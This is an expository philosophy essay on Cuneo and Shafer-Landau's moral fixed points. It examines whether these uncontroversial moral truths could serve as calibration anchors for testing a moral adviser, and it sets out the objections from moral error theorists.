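# Moral Fixed Points as Tests of a Moral Judge

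## What moral fixed points are and how they could test a judge

Moral fixed points are moral propositions that, according to some philosophers, nobody who thinks competently about morality can give up. The usual examples are that it is wrong to torture people for fun or to slaughter a fellow person for recreation. The term's current use comes from *The moral fixed points* (Cuneo and Shafer-Landau 2014), which lists ten such propositions. John Rawls had earlier written of "provisional fixed points", meaning convictions that a theory of justice should fit but that might still change. In the broad sense, a moral fixed point is any substantive moral proposition that its defenders regard as non-negotiable. In Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's stricter sense, it must also be a conceptual truth, meaning it is true because of the nature of the concepts that make it up.

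Propositions as uncontroversial as the wrongness of recreational slaughter might help people decide whom to trust, even though nobody needs advice on them. Suppose a hospital wants an outside adviser on assisted dying. The adviser is a *moral judge*, meaning any person, group or AI system whose moral verdicts someone is considering relying on. Assisted dying is a *disputed question*, one on which informed and careful people disagree. The hospital can't check the adviser's verdict directly, because that would require an agreed answer, and if it had one it would hardly need the adviser.

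A cook faces a similar problem when checking the temperature inside a roast with a thermometer of unknown accuracy. Texas A&M AgriLife Extension's *Calibrating Your Food Thermometer* describes a way to test the thermometer. The cook stirs ice and clean water together, puts at least two inches of the stem into the mixture, waits 15 seconds and reads the dial. The thermometer is accurate if it reads within two degrees of 32°F. If it doesn't, the cook turns the pointer until it shows 32. Boiling water provides a second check. Measurement specialists, like the philosophers, use the term "fixed points." The *Guide on Secondary Thermometry* from BIPM, the international bureau for weights and measures, uses it for certain known temperatures that serve as calibration points, such as those at which pure substances melt or freeze.

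*Calibration* here means checking a source's answers where someone already knows the right answer, to decide how far to trust it where nobody does. This works with a thermometer for two reasons. People know the temperature of ice water without consulting the thermometer being tested. And a dial thermometer uses one mechanism for the whole scale, so correct readings at 32°F and 212°F are decent evidence that a reading of 165°F is also correct.

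In the moral version, fixed points take the place of ice water. A tester asks the judge questions with known answers, such as whether it is wrong to humiliate someone simply for pleasure, and checks the judge's verdicts against them. A fixed point used as a test item is called an *anchor*. If the judge gets the anchors wrong, the hospital has a reason to look for another judge. Correct verdicts give it some reason to listen to the judge on assisted dying. How strong that reason is depends on whether moral judgment, like a thermometer, uses the same mechanism for easy and hard cases, which the idea of a fixed point doesn't settle.

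### What a moral fixed point claims

Most of Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's examples concern acts that are *pro tanto* wrong, meaning wrong in one respect that always counts against the act but that other considerations can outweigh. Breaking a promise to meet a friend is plausibly pro tanto wrong. If someone breaks the promise to drive an injured stranger to hospital, the broken promise still counts against the act, but the stranger's need counts for more. An *overall verdict* is a judgment of what is right or wrong after weighing every consideration, and here it is presumably that the driver did the right thing. The hospital's question about assisted dying calls for an overall verdict. Two people could agree that killing and leaving a patient in agony are both pro tanto wrong and still reach opposite answers to that question.

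Strictly, each fixed point is also limited to beings like us, in worlds like ours. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau mean mortal, embodied creatures who feel pleasure and pain, in a world with roughly Earth's laws of nature. They added the qualification out of caution, because killing might not be even pro tanto wrong in a world where people spontaneously regenerate a short time after being killed. Physical fixed points have conditions too. According to guidance from the State of Indiana, a thermometer in boiling water should read 212°F only if the water is distilled and at one atmosphere of pressure, and tap water in unknown conditions will most likely boil at least two degrees lower, perhaps five. Such conditions don't make either kind of fixed point a worse test, provided the tester knows what they are.

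Moral fixed points are said to be conceptual truths. A standard candidate for a conceptual truth outside morality is that sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. Someone who denied this would seem not to have grasped what a set is. Other conceptual truths can be less obvious. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau count among the candidates the claim that a justified true belief may fall short of knowledge, which was far from obvious before Edmund Gettier published his counterexamples to the older definition of knowledge in 1963. For example, a person who reads the time from a stopped clock when it happens to be right has good grounds and a true belief but arguably does not know the time. So a conceptual truth need not be an empty tautology, and the moral fixed points are supposed to have real moral content. Kyriacou, in *From Moral Fixed Points to Epistemic Fixed Points*, illustrates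 the view with the proposition that torturing children for fun is pro tanto wrong.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau introduced moral fixed points in defence of *moral nonnaturalism*, the view that some moral truths are not identical with, or made true only by, natural facts. In one of their examples, a senior colleague with a sadistic streak publicly humiliates a junior colleague with a clever put-down. The natural facts include the words, the distress and the tension in the room. Nonnaturalists hold that these facts do not by themselves make it true that humiliating people for pleasure is wrong. Naturalists disagree, but they can use the same proposition to test a judge, because the test's answers must be true but it matters little what makes them true.

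*Moral error theory* poses a more serious problem for the test. Error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to state facts but that none of them is true, because there are no moral facts. The philosopher Richard Joyce, for instance, argues that morality presupposes categorical reasons, which bind people whatever they happen to want, and that no such reasons exist. An error theorist may detest the put-down at the party and wish someone would stop it, while denying that it was wrong. If error theory is correct, the moral test's whole answer key is mistaken. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau respond that error theorists suffer from a conceptual deficiency, though they use the term loosely enough to include brilliant people misled by bad arguments. Evers and Streumer (2016) reject that charge in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*

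### From one's own beliefs to another judge

The idea of using fixed points as a check comes from Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's reply to an evolutionary argument against moral knowledge. According to that argument, natural selection favoured moral beliefs that were useful, whether or not they were true, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if people's moral beliefs were largely correct. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau answer that any moral system for beings like us has to include the fixed points, which leaves much less room for error than the argument assumes. They concede that evolution, upbringing, class and historical position may well have distorted some deeply held convictions. But they think people can correct for at least some of these influences by using the fixed points to scrutinise their other moral beliefs, "certifying some, and rejecting others".

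The beliefs in that passage are "our" beliefs. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau do not spell out a procedure, but the passage is most naturally read as describing a consistency check. Someone raised to think that victors may mock their prisoners for sport notices that this conviction conflicts with the fixed point about humiliation. Using the fixed point as a premise, they infer that the conviction is false and give it up. Elsewhere in the paper, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say it is an open question how much more moral knowledge people can gain by inference from the fixed points.

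Using moral fixed points to test another judge extends the idea, and the extension needs its own defence. None of the ten listed propositions entails an answer about assisted dying, so the hospital cannot derive the correct verdict and compare the adviser's with it. It has to infer from the adviser's record on the ten propositions how reliable the adviser is in general, and from that how likely the adviser's verdict on assisted dying is to be true. This argument is inductive, and it can fail even if all ten propositions are true.

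Cuneo and Shafer-Landau hold that someone who rejects a few fixed points is to that extent an incompetent moral thinker, and that someone who rejects a large number is not really thinking about morality at all. They leave open where the threshold lies. They also hold that a fully competent moral thinker is disposed to affirm the fixed points when considering them. If they are right, rejecting fixed points is fairly secure evidence against a judge. Trusting a judge requires the converse inference, from affirming the fixed points to being competent with moral concepts, and then a further inference from that competence to skill in applying the concepts to hard cases.

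That inference is open to doubt because, on Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's own account, nearly everyone across times and cultures endorses the fixed points. People on both sides of the dispute over assisted dying therefore affirm them, but the two sides cannot both be right, so a perfect score on the fixed points cannot by itself show which side to believe.

### Four requirements for a set of anchors

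A good score on a set of anchors means little unless the propositions in it are true, the tester knows them without relying on the judge, there are enough of them, and they bear on the disputed questions.

An anchor must be true, and this is the easiest requirement to take for granted. A false anchor does more harm than a missing one, because it penalises the better judge. A tester in a slave-holding society might have thought it beyond question that some people are fit only to serve, put that proposition on the list, and marked down the judges who rightly rejected it. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are confident about their ten examples but allow that they may have made mistakes in choosing them.

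The demand for independent knowledge guards against *epistemic circularity*, which means using a source's own outputs to vouch for it. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared this to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. The term comes from William Alston, whose *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) works through the case of sense perception. Someone collects a large sample of perceptual beliefs, finds that 97 per cent of them are true, and concludes that perception is reliable. But to check whether there really was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, the investigator has to look, examine a photograph or read an instrument, all of which rely on perception. The argument is not logically circular, because the conclusion is not among the premises, but nobody can accept the premises without already trusting perception in practice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's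 *Epistemic Circularity* describes a simpler case from Jonathan Vogel, in which a driver called Roxanne tests her fuel gauge by noting what it reads, believing that the tank is as full as it reads, and concluding that the gauge has a perfect record. Alston thinks that a circular argument can still justify a belief, so long as perceptual beliefs do not need a prior proof that perception is reliable, but that it cannot rationally persuade anyone who truly doubts the source. He later added that crystal-ball gazing, if it were reliable, could be supported in the same way, so the procedure does not help to tell good sources from bad ones.

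A hospital would repeat Roxanne's mistake if it asked the adviser which answers to put in the answer key. Yet testing one judge is easier than testing moral judgment as a whole. Alston points out that sending a second person to look for the goldfinch hardly changes the logic of the situation, and he is right if the question is whether human perception is reliable. But a second person can sensibly check whether one particular birdwatcher has good eyesight. Likewise, people can use their own moral judgment to test someone else's without assuming that the other person is reliable.

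The philosopher Robert Cummins asked for more than this. According to Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, Cummins argued in 1998 that the answer key for testing philosophical intuitions, the immediate judgments philosophers make about cases, must not come from the intuitions themselves or from any other source that still needs calibration. Only a fully worked-out theory of the subject could supply such a key, and anyone who had that theory would no longer need the intuitions. Irikefe objects that eyesight would fail the same standard. An ophthalmologist relies on their own eyesight to test a patient's, and even if someone has tested the ophthalmologist, the chain of tests eventually ends with someone whose eyesight nobody has checked. This seems a good objection to Cummins's demand, but it doesn't affect the weaker demand that the key not come from the judge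 under test. A key from a different person still may not be independent, because a tester and a judge who share an upbringing may share its mistakes.

A judge who answered three yes-or-no anchors at random would get them all right one time in eight. With ten anchors, the chance falls to about one in a thousand. Overlap between anchors is probably a bigger problem than lucky guessing. Ten anchors that all condemn gratuitous cruelty test much the same thing, so the number of anchors means little until someone has decided what makes two of them different.

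The question of whether anchors bear on disputed questions has a precedent in astronomy. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his critics asked whether the telescope had produced them. Cummins thought the telescope should be pointed at things of known size, shape and distance to see what distortions it introduced. But Edouard Machery, in a passage that Irikefe quotes, observes that Galileo's telescope was tested on towers and other objects on Earth, never on lunar craters, and that the moon's landscape might have been different in kind. Martin Horky, one of Galileo's opponents, exploited that gap. A critic of the moral test can similarly object that correctly judging torture for fun may reveal little about how the same judge will handle a dying patient's request for help.

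Meeting all four requirements at once may be hard. The propositions that a tester can most safely treat as true and known are those that almost nobody denies, and Irikefe quotes Cummins's view that a test is pointless when everyone, including the subject, already agrees on the items. Harder anchors would better distinguish between judges, but they would also be closer to the questions the hospital wanted help with, and the hospital would have less right to be sure of the answers.

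## Drawing up the candidates: Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's list and the case for it

A tester looking for anchors can start with the ten propositions that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau give as examples. In paraphrase:

- Killing another person for recreation is pro tanto wrong.
- Breaking a promise that someone is relying on, merely because keeping it would be a nuisance, is pro tanto wrong.
- Humiliating people purely for enjoyment is pro tanto wrong.
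- Torturing people merely for having inconvenienced you is pro tanto wrong.
- Placing heavy burdens on people merely because of how they look is pro tanto wrong.
- Killing many innocent people to satisfy a mild desire is pro tanto wrong.
- Thanking a benefactor who gave up a great deal, and did so from pure altruism, is morally admirable.
- There is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and costs very little.
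- Other things being equal, people should act justly when doing so costs them nothing.
- Other people's interests sometimes matter more, morally, than one's own.

These propositions are secure largely because of how they are worded. In the six about wrongdoing, the motive is always too weak to excuse the act, and in the ones about aid and justice, the sacrifice is tiny. Without "costs very little", the proposition about aid becomes a claim about how much people must give up for strangers, which philosophers have argued over for decades. The proposition about other people's interests is safe because "sometimes" makes it a weak claim. A judge could affirm it even if he thought that anyone else's interests outweighed his own only very rarely. A tester who wants propositions this certain therefore has to keep the qualifications, even where they make a proposition less interesting.

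Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau have since extended the list in *The Moral Universe*, where they call fixed points "necessary moral truisms" and include the requirement to protect one's children from lethal danger. They state that requirement without the words "pro tanto", which a tester should probably put back. If a parent could save a child only by driving into a crowd of other children, the requirement would still give the parent a reason to do so, but presumably not a decisive one.

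Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say that their original list of ten is incomplete and may contain mistakes. They also restrict the fixed points to beings like us in worlds like ours. Such beings have some empathy, can make friends, value themselves, reason at least minimally, and do not lose their whole memory every day. These traits matter because promising would hardly work among people who forgot everything overnight, and a put-down would do little harm to a creature with no self-esteem. In a world like ours, people also do not pop in and out of existence. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau added the restriction only as a precaution and would drop it if the fixed points turned out to hold in every possible world.

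Some moral theories treat virtue, reasons, or better and worse outcomes as more basic than wrongness, and a few would drop the idea of wrongness altogether. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau don't mind which terms people use, provided that the acts in question merit moral criticism or approval. So a judge who calls the put-down cruel but never calls it wrong has given the right answer.

### Minimally eccentric moral systems

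The case for these propositions begins with the older question of what makes a set of norms *moral*, rather than a code of manners or a strategy for getting rich. Philosophers have often answered that it is the norms' form. R. M. Hare, who taught at Oxford in the mid-twentieth century, held that a commitment is moral if the person who holds it would apply it to everyone in similar circumstances and gives it overriding importance. This test places no direct limit on content, so a code that required everyone to torture whoever inconvenienced them, and to put doing so above everything else, could pass it.

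Cuneo and Shafer-Landau prefer a test of content, based on the idea of a *minimally eccentric moral system*. This is a consistent and reasonably comprehensive set of moral propositions for beings like us in a world like ours. A set is reasonably comprehensive if its propositions concern nearly every situation people might find themselves in and, usually with the help of ordinary facts, yield verdicts about many of them. The ten examples alone would not qualify, since they don't cover what to do about taxes, divorce or assisted dying. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau claim that nothing counts as a moral system unless it includes a wide enough range of the fixed points. They compare the fixed points to borders on an atlas of possible normative systems, separating morality from prudence, aesthetics and the rest.

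Taken alone, the phrase "a sufficiently wide range" allows for a moral system that omits one or two fixed points, so a judge who rejected a single anchor might just be working within an unusual system. But Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also say that any system of moral norms for beings like us must include the fixed points, which rules out omissions. On this stricter formulation every missed anchor is a mistake, while on the looser one a tester learns much only when a judge misses many. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's remarks about people suggest a combination of the two, since they hold that rejecting a few fixed points makes someone a less competent moral thinker and that rejecting many takes the person outside morality.

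Swinburne (2024), in *How to Define 'Moral Realism'*, defends a similar proposal but keeps something of Hare's approach. For Swinburne, a morally good action is one that is overall important to do because of a universalisable principle, and that principle must belong to a system that includes almost all of certain moral fixed points. "Almost all" is stricter than "a sufficiently wide range", though both allow some omissions. Swinburne thinks people can reach such a system from their existing beliefs through *reflective equilibrium*, adjusting general principles and particular judgments against each other until they fit.

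Cuneo and Shafer-Landau name Thomas Reid and Philippa Foot as predecessors. Reid held that anyone who thinks competently about morality must accept what he called the first principles of morals. Foot, arguing against Hare in the twentieth century, pointed to words such as "rude" and "just", which philosophers call *thick* terms because they combine an evaluation with substantial description. Disapproving of people tying their own shoelaces doesn't make it rude, because the act would also have to be connected in some way with offence or disrespect. Foot concluded that the concept of rudeness itself limits what could count as rude. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau extend her point to "wrong", a *thin* term with little or no obvious description.

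This extension is harder to accept. People who disagree about assisted dying both seem to use "wrong" competently, so the concept has to be flexible enough for them to disagree while still meaning the same thing by the word. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also need the concept to rule out such disagreement about recreational slaughter. That is possible, since many concepts have clear cases and a broad disputed middle.

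The fixed points could mark the borders of morality and still be false. Any system of astrology has to include the claim that the positions of the planets shape people's lives, and that claim is false. It also doesn't follow that anyone should care about what lies inside the borders. Someone might ask why people should live by morality when they could live by "schmorality", a rival system that leaves out some central fixed points. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau call this an excellent question but decline to answer it, partly because it would need its own essay and partly because every philosopher who believes in moral facts faces it. Bengson and colleagues return to it in a chapter called "Why Be Moral?"

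### Four marks of a conceptual truth

Belonging to every moral system doesn't by itself show that a proposition is true, so Cuneo and Shafer-Landau argue that the fixed points are conceptual truths. They have no general criterion for recognising a conceptual truth, but they list four marks that suggest a proposition is one: necessity, framework status, bewilderment at denial, and knowability *a priori*, or without observational evidence. The claim that sets with the same members are identical can serve as a non-moral comparison.

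*Necessity* means that the proposition could not have been false. Two different sets, for example, could not have had exactly the same members, however the universe had turned out. Similarly, if it is pro tanto wrong to humiliate people purely for enjoyment, this holds in every possible world sufficiently like ours, whereas French law could have made people drive on the left. An error theorist can accept that the proposition would be necessary if it were true and still deny that it is true. Some necessary truths are not conceptual. On the standard view, water could not have been anything other than H₂O, but chemists had to discover by experiment that it is H₂O.

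A proposition has *framework status* when it helps to settle what people are talking about. Two clubs, such as a chess club and a choir, can have exactly the same members. Someone who insisted that two sets could too would seem to be talking about clubs, or something like them, and not about sets. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's own example is theological. They say that if someone joins in religious discussion but rejects the sentence "God is a perfect being", this is good reason to think that the person is not using the theistic concept of God. A moral example is a guest who hears a put-down designed to humiliate someone and finds nothing against it because the joke was good. The guest is plausibly assessing the speaker's wit and has not yet made a moral judgment.

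Denying such a proposition tends to provoke *bewilderment* in people who understand it. A student who said that two sets could differ without differing in their members would probably be asked to repeat it. As a moral example, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau quote the philosopher Sharon Street, a critic of moral realism, who writes that it seems "almost crazy" to deny that it is wrong to slaughter a baby in front of her captive mother. They also offer a tentative explanation of the reaction. When we consider the proposition that no dogs are bathtubs, it seems true, even necessarily true, whereas the proposition that all dogs are bathtubs does not. Following Alvin Plantinga, they call this experience of a proposition seeming true *impulsional evidence*, and they suggest that moral fixed points produce a great deal of it.

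Bewilderment is probably weaker evidence of conceptual truth than it first appears. A person who denied that the Earth existed yesterday would also baffle everyone, although its existence yesterday is not a conceptual truth, so bafflement shows only that a claim is obvious, not why. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also point out that a proposition can belong to the framework of morality without its denial being bewildering. An error theorist might grant that the fixed points help define morality, but think it sane to reject them on the ground that they would require categorical reasons and there are none.

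The remaining mark, *knowability a priori*, concerns how people could come to know the proposition. Anyone who understands "set" and "member" can know, without inspecting any sets, that sets with the same members are identical. Similarly, someone who grasps what humiliation is can know, without surveying victims, that humiliating people purely for enjoyment is wrong. A child presumably has to see or suffer some humiliation to acquire the concept, but a priori knowledge can depend on experience in that way. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau add that empirical discoveries could still undermine such knowledge. Their claim is again conditional, that the fixed points are good candidates for a priori knowledge if anyone can know them at all.

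Cuneo and Shafer-Landau claim only that having all four marks gives good reason to think a proposition is a conceptual truth. They say explicitly that a proposition could have all four without being one. The strength of that reason depends mostly on framework status and bewilderment, because the other two marks are conditional and an error theorist can accept them. Evers and Streumer, who deny that error theorists are conceptually deficient, are unlikely to find framework status and bewilderment decisive.

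Kyriacou argues that the four marks also apply outside ethics, to certain propositions about knowledge. One is the *factivity condition*, according to which people can know only what is true. Someone who believes, with good reason, that the train leaves at six does not know it if the train leaves at five. Kyriacou concludes that anyone with reason to accept moral fixed points has equal reason to accept epistemic ones. This parallel gives the moral candidates some support, though a philosopher who already doubts that there are conceptual truths will doubt both.

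### Concepts and their essences

The marks indicate that a proposition is a fixed point, but they don't explain what makes it true. For that, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau turn to a theory of concepts that they call the traditional view and trace from Aristotle to the nineteenth-century logician Gottlob Frege.

On this view, a concept is an abstract way of thinking about an object or a property, not a word or something in a person's head, and it would exist even if nobody ever used it. Different people can share a concept, and one person can think of the same thing through several concepts. "The morning star" and "the evening star", for example, express two ways of thinking about Venus, and people used both long before they realised they were talking about the same planet. Concepts combine to form propositions, which are what people believe, doubt or deny.

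Concepts also have *essences*. Bengson and colleagues explain a thing's essence as what it is to be that thing. English speakers could have used the same word, "wrong", to mean purple, but a concept about purple could not have been the concept of being wrong. On the traditional view, part of the essence of the concept of being wrong is that it applies to exactly the things that are wrong, if there are any.

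This allows Cuneo and Shafer-Landau to give a sufficient condition for conceptual truth. A proposition of the form "x is F" is a conceptual truth if the essence of the concept F guarantees that, necessarily, whatever falls under the concept x also falls under F. They leave open whether some propositions might be conceptual truths because of the essence of x, or of x and F together.

In Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's leading example, x is the recreational slaughter of a fellow person and F is being wrong. Suppose a party of hunters shoots a stranger for sport. The killing falls under the concept of recreational slaughter. If Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right, the essence of the concept of being wrong guarantees that any such killing in a world like ours falls under it too. The killing would then be pro tanto wrong, and no further fact about the hunters' society or anyone's attitude to hunting would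 be needed to make it so.

The two concepts remain distinct under this definition, since many wrong acts are not recreational slaughter. Someone who calls the hunt wrong also says more than that it was a hunt. This is how a conceptual truth can be substantive. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau give some non-moral candidates that are plainly substantive, including the claim that a statement can be meaningful without being either empirically verifiable or true by definition. The logical positivists of the early twentieth century built a movement on denying that claim.

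The claim about meaningfulness, like the claim that justified true belief may fall short of knowledge, was not obvious, even though the positivists understood the word "meaningful" as well as anyone. Other conceptual truths, such as that all red things are red, are glaringly evident, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau place the moral fixed points near this end of the range. Their theory also allows for moral conceptual truths that nobody finds evident. If any exist, they could bear on questions that people now dispute, but a tester could not use them as anchors until someone had established that they were true.

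Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also distinguish conceptual truths from *analytic* truths. An analytic truth, as philosophers have often understood the term, is a sentence that is true purely because of what its words mean, such as "All bachelors are unmarried." If English speakers started using "bachelor" for a kind of fish, the sentence would no longer be analytic, but the proposition it now expresses would be unaffected, because propositions consist of concepts, not words. Some concepts have no words, perhaps because people have not discovered them yet or because they are too complex for people ever to discover. Every analytic sentence may express a conceptual truth, but there could be conceptual truths that no sentence in any language expresses. So philosophers cannot refute the claim about recreational slaughter just by showing that a dictionary entry for "wrong" does not mention it.

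Most true propositions are true because of facts outside them. The proposition that a certain president owns a pair of glasses, for example, is true because he owns some. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think conceptual truths do not need any such fact to make them true. There may also be a fact in the world that it is wrong to impose agony on people solely for personal gain, but on their view the proposition does not depend on that fact, because its concepts already guarantee its truth.

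How much of this to accept depends on the traditional view, which Cuneo and Shafer-Landau describe but do not defend because, they say, a defence is beyond the scope of the paper. They say their argument is mostly indirect. If the theory lets moral nonnaturalists answer their critics, including those who appeal to evolution or moral disagreement, that is a reason to accept it. The argument gives less reason to a naturalist who doesn't need those answers.

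Bengson and colleagues add that the moral status of certain types of act is part of what those acts are, as well as something that moral concepts guarantee. On that view, being wrong is part of the nature of humiliating people for pleasure. A philosopher who distrusted the theory of concepts could still accept this claim about acts, but would then have to accept that acts have essences.

### From the concept of wrongness to human beings

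One difficulty for the theory is that the fixed points apply to beings like us, with human bodies, pains and friendships, but the concept of being wrong does not appear to contain any information about human psychology. If it doesn't, it is hard to see how the essence of that concept could guarantee anything about people.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reply with a distinction from the philosopher Kit Fine between immediate and mediate essence. Fine's example is the set whose only member is Socrates. Containing Socrates is part of the set's *immediate essence*, and being a man is part of the immediate essence of Socrates. So containing a man is part of the set's *mediate essence*, even though its immediate essence includes nothing about men. A thing's mediate essence includes the essences of whatever its own essence involves, the essences of whatever those involve, and so on.

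Concepts can also form chains. Suppose it belongs to the immediate essence of the concept of a human being that it applies only to material objects, and to the immediate essence of the concept of a material object that it applies only to things that take up space. Then it is a *mediate conceptual truth* that human beings take up space. Someone could have a decent grasp of what a human being is without ever having thought of that proposition.

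Cuneo and Shafer-Landau sketch a similar chain for wrongness. Only rational agents can act wrongly, so a fox that kills every hen does nothing wrong. They suggest that this restriction belongs to the immediate essence of the concept of being wrong. The concept of a rational agent applies only to beings who can form intentions and carry them out, whom they call intentional agents. The concept of an intentional agent, they say, arguably must apply to ordinary human beings. The concept of an ordinary human being applies to beings like us, who are mortal, embodied, capable of pain and so on.

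The step from intentional agents to human beings seems the least secure, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau themselves qualify it with "arguably." In Fine's example, each item involves the next, as the set involves Socrates. It is less clear that the concept of an intentional agent involves human beings, since a person could apparently understand what it is to form and carry out an intention without having any particular species in mind.

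More importantly, they also concede that the chain does not establish that the wrongness of recreational slaughter is a mediate conceptual truth. It is meant to show only how the concept of being wrong could have implications for beings like us, which answers the difficulty about psychology. The same chain runs from wrongness to human beings whether the proposition at the end concerns slaughter or whistling, and nobody thinks it is a conceptual truth that whistling is wrong. At most, the chain shows that human conduct is the kind of thing that can be wrong, and something else is needed to show which human conduct is wrong. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau mention that another chain might begin from the non-moral side, with the concept of recreational slaughter, but they do not construct it.

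The distinction does explain why conceptual truths differ in how evident they are. An immediate conceptual truth is often plain to anyone who grasps the concepts, while someone who has to follow a long chain of reasoning can easily lose track. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think that the moral fixed points are mediate yet highly evident, because what the moral concepts imply is "lying just below the surface". On this account they can say that some fixed points follow from more general principles, and they do so when answering the complaint that the ten examples are unconnected.

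### How a fixed point could still be illusory

A proposition can be highly evident without being certain. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say that while someone attends closely to the proposition that torturing people for fun is wrong, it is very hard to conceive of a situation in which nothing is morally amiss with doing so. They add that Bart Streumer, himself an error theorist, considers error theory so radical that it is literally incredible. But once their attention wanders, a person may start to wonder about the arguments against moral facts, or whether moral concepts have some deep, unnoticed defect.

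Cuneo and Shafer-Landau compare this with doubts in other fields. It is hard to believe that there are no numbers while thinking about two and three making five, until one reads the philosopher Hartry Field, who argues that there are none. It seems impossible for a contradiction to be true until one learns that some logicians accept true contradictions because of the Liar paradox, which comes from a sentence that describes itself as false. A person can take these arguments seriously and still find the original propositions evident.

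Cuneo and Shafer-Landau accept that the fixed points might be false, in the sense that the available evidence cannot rule out that they are *illusory*. They use this term for propositions that seem evidently true, even after long reflection, but turn out to be false, and everyone knows of some. They do not accept the stronger claim that there is a possible world like ours in which people like us may torture for fun without doing anything even pro tanto wrong, since they believe the fixed points are necessary. Nor do they think that their reasonable beliefs leave room for such a world. They don't regard the possibility that the fixed points are illusory as sufficient reason to deny that they are conceptual truths. They use "may" in the same sense when they admit that their list of ten may contain mistakes.

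Frege provides a good example of an illusory proposition, though Cuneo and Shafer-Landau don't use it. His account of arithmetic relied on a principle which implied that, for any condition, there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. This seems about as evident as anything in the subject. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege with a counterexample, the condition of being a set that is not a member of itself. The set of exactly the things that meet this condition would be a member of itself if and only if it was not, so there can be no such set, and the principle is false.

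A tester can accept this degree of doubt, since nearly every answer key depends on something that could in theory be wrong. But thinking harder about an anchor does not reliably show whether it is illusory, because illusory propositions can survive a lot of hard thinking. Russell refuted Frege's principle by deriving a contradiction from it. It is not obvious what discovery could refute the proposition that it is wrong to humiliate people for fun.

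## Whether the candidates are conceptually guaranteed

If the moral fixed points are conceptual truths, anyone who rejects one has some kind of trouble with the concepts in it. Moral error theorists, who deny that anything is wrong, reject all of them. Several published objections to Cuneo and Shafer-Landau begin with these philosophers, who seem to understand moral concepts about as well as their opponents do.

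### Error theory without conceptual deficiency

Ingram (2015), in *The Moral Fixed Points: Reply to Cuneo and Shafer-Landau*, is sympathetic to moral nonnaturalism but thinks this version of it wrongly implies that error theorists make a conceptual mistake. Someone who rejects a conceptual truth might lack one of the concepts, misunderstand it, or understand it but fail to see what it implies. Ingram argues that error theorists neither lack moral concepts nor misunderstand them, because they agree with nonnaturalists about what moral talk means. Both think that anyone who calls a put-down wrong is ascribing a nonnatural property to it. They disagree about whether such properties exist, which is a metaphysical question.

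So the accusation has to be that error theorists fail to see what their concepts imply. Ingram says this needs independent support, since otherwise Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would be making it only to save their theory. As support, they argue that error theorists use a suspect method, rejecting highly evident moral propositions on the strength of far more controversial claims, such as the claim that there are no categorical reasons.

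Ingram replies that philosophers do this all the time. It seems obvious that time is real, that people have free will and that they have fairly stable characters, yet there are philosophers who deny each of these things because of an argument. He gives a rough four-step picture of how philosophical inquiry ought to go:

1. Identify your intuitions about the subject and make them consistent.
2. Develop a theory that would vindicate them, and accept it if it passes the usual tests for theories.
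3. If it fails, revise it and test it again.
4. If no revision works, accept that the intuitions were mistaken and explain why.

An error theorist may have followed every step. Suppose she begins with the conviction that it is wrong to humiliate people for pleasure. She tries nonnaturalism and finds nonnatural properties too mysterious to accept. She then tries identifying wrongness with a natural property, such as causing distress, and decides that this doesn't capture what she was convinced of. Having run out of theories, she concludes that the conviction was false. Ingram allows that she may have made a mistake along the way. A nonnaturalist will say that she gave up on nonnatural properties too soon, and a naturalist will say the same about natural ones. But Ingram finds nothing wrong with her method, and unless her method is at fault, the charge of conceptual deficiency has no support.

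This seems a good answer to the complaint about method. It doesn't quite show that the error theorist has missed nothing, because people can reason well by ordinary standards and still overlook an implication. The philosophers who defined knowledge as justified true belief before 1963 were not careless, but they had overlooked a conceptual truth if Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right about that example, though "deficiency" is a harsh word for that. Ingram's argument does establish that nobody can detect the error theorist's deficiency from how she reasons. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would first have to show that the fixed points are conceptual truths, and then infer that she has missed something.

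### The charge of intellectual vice

Kyriacou (2017), in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency*, accepts that if there are moral fixed points, error theorists are deficient in some way. Ingram argues that error theorists aren't deficient and that there are therefore no fixed points, whereas Kyriacou tries to say what the deficiency is. He also complains that Ingram offers no rival explanation of the four marks that made the fixed points look like conceptual truths.

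Kyriacou appeals to character. A callous or sadistic person might fail to see that torturing children for fun is wrong, and some psychologists and philosophers think psychopaths don't understand moral words as other people do. Error theorists are not like this, since they find the fixed points as intuitive as everyone else does. Kyriacou therefore suggests that they are only *meta-conceptually* deficient, meaning that they grasp the fixed points in ordinary moral thought but refuse to acknowledge them when doing philosophy. He compares this with Hume's suggestion that people may be disposed to believe everyday generalisations about the future yet resist them on reflection. Streumer's position is odder still. He defends an error theory about all normative judgments, argues that nobody can believe it, and, as he and Evers note, does not believe it himself.

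Kyriacou appeals to intellectual vices to explain why error theorists resist what they grasp. He suggests that they may be stubbornly and narrow-mindedly attached to a strict form of naturalism that prioritizes assuming few kinds of things exist over preserving what seems true. He calls the result "theory-induced blindness", a phrase he borrows from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

Ingram (2018), in *Are Moral Error Theorists Intellectually Vicious?*, replies that a charge of vice without evidence is just name-calling, and that this one is hard to support. Kyriacou first has to show that error theorists have misbehaved. Accepting a theory that conflicts with one's intuitions is the right thing to do if the theory is true, so error theorists have misbehaved only if the proposed fixed points really are fixed points, which is the claim Kyriacou introduced the vice to help defend.

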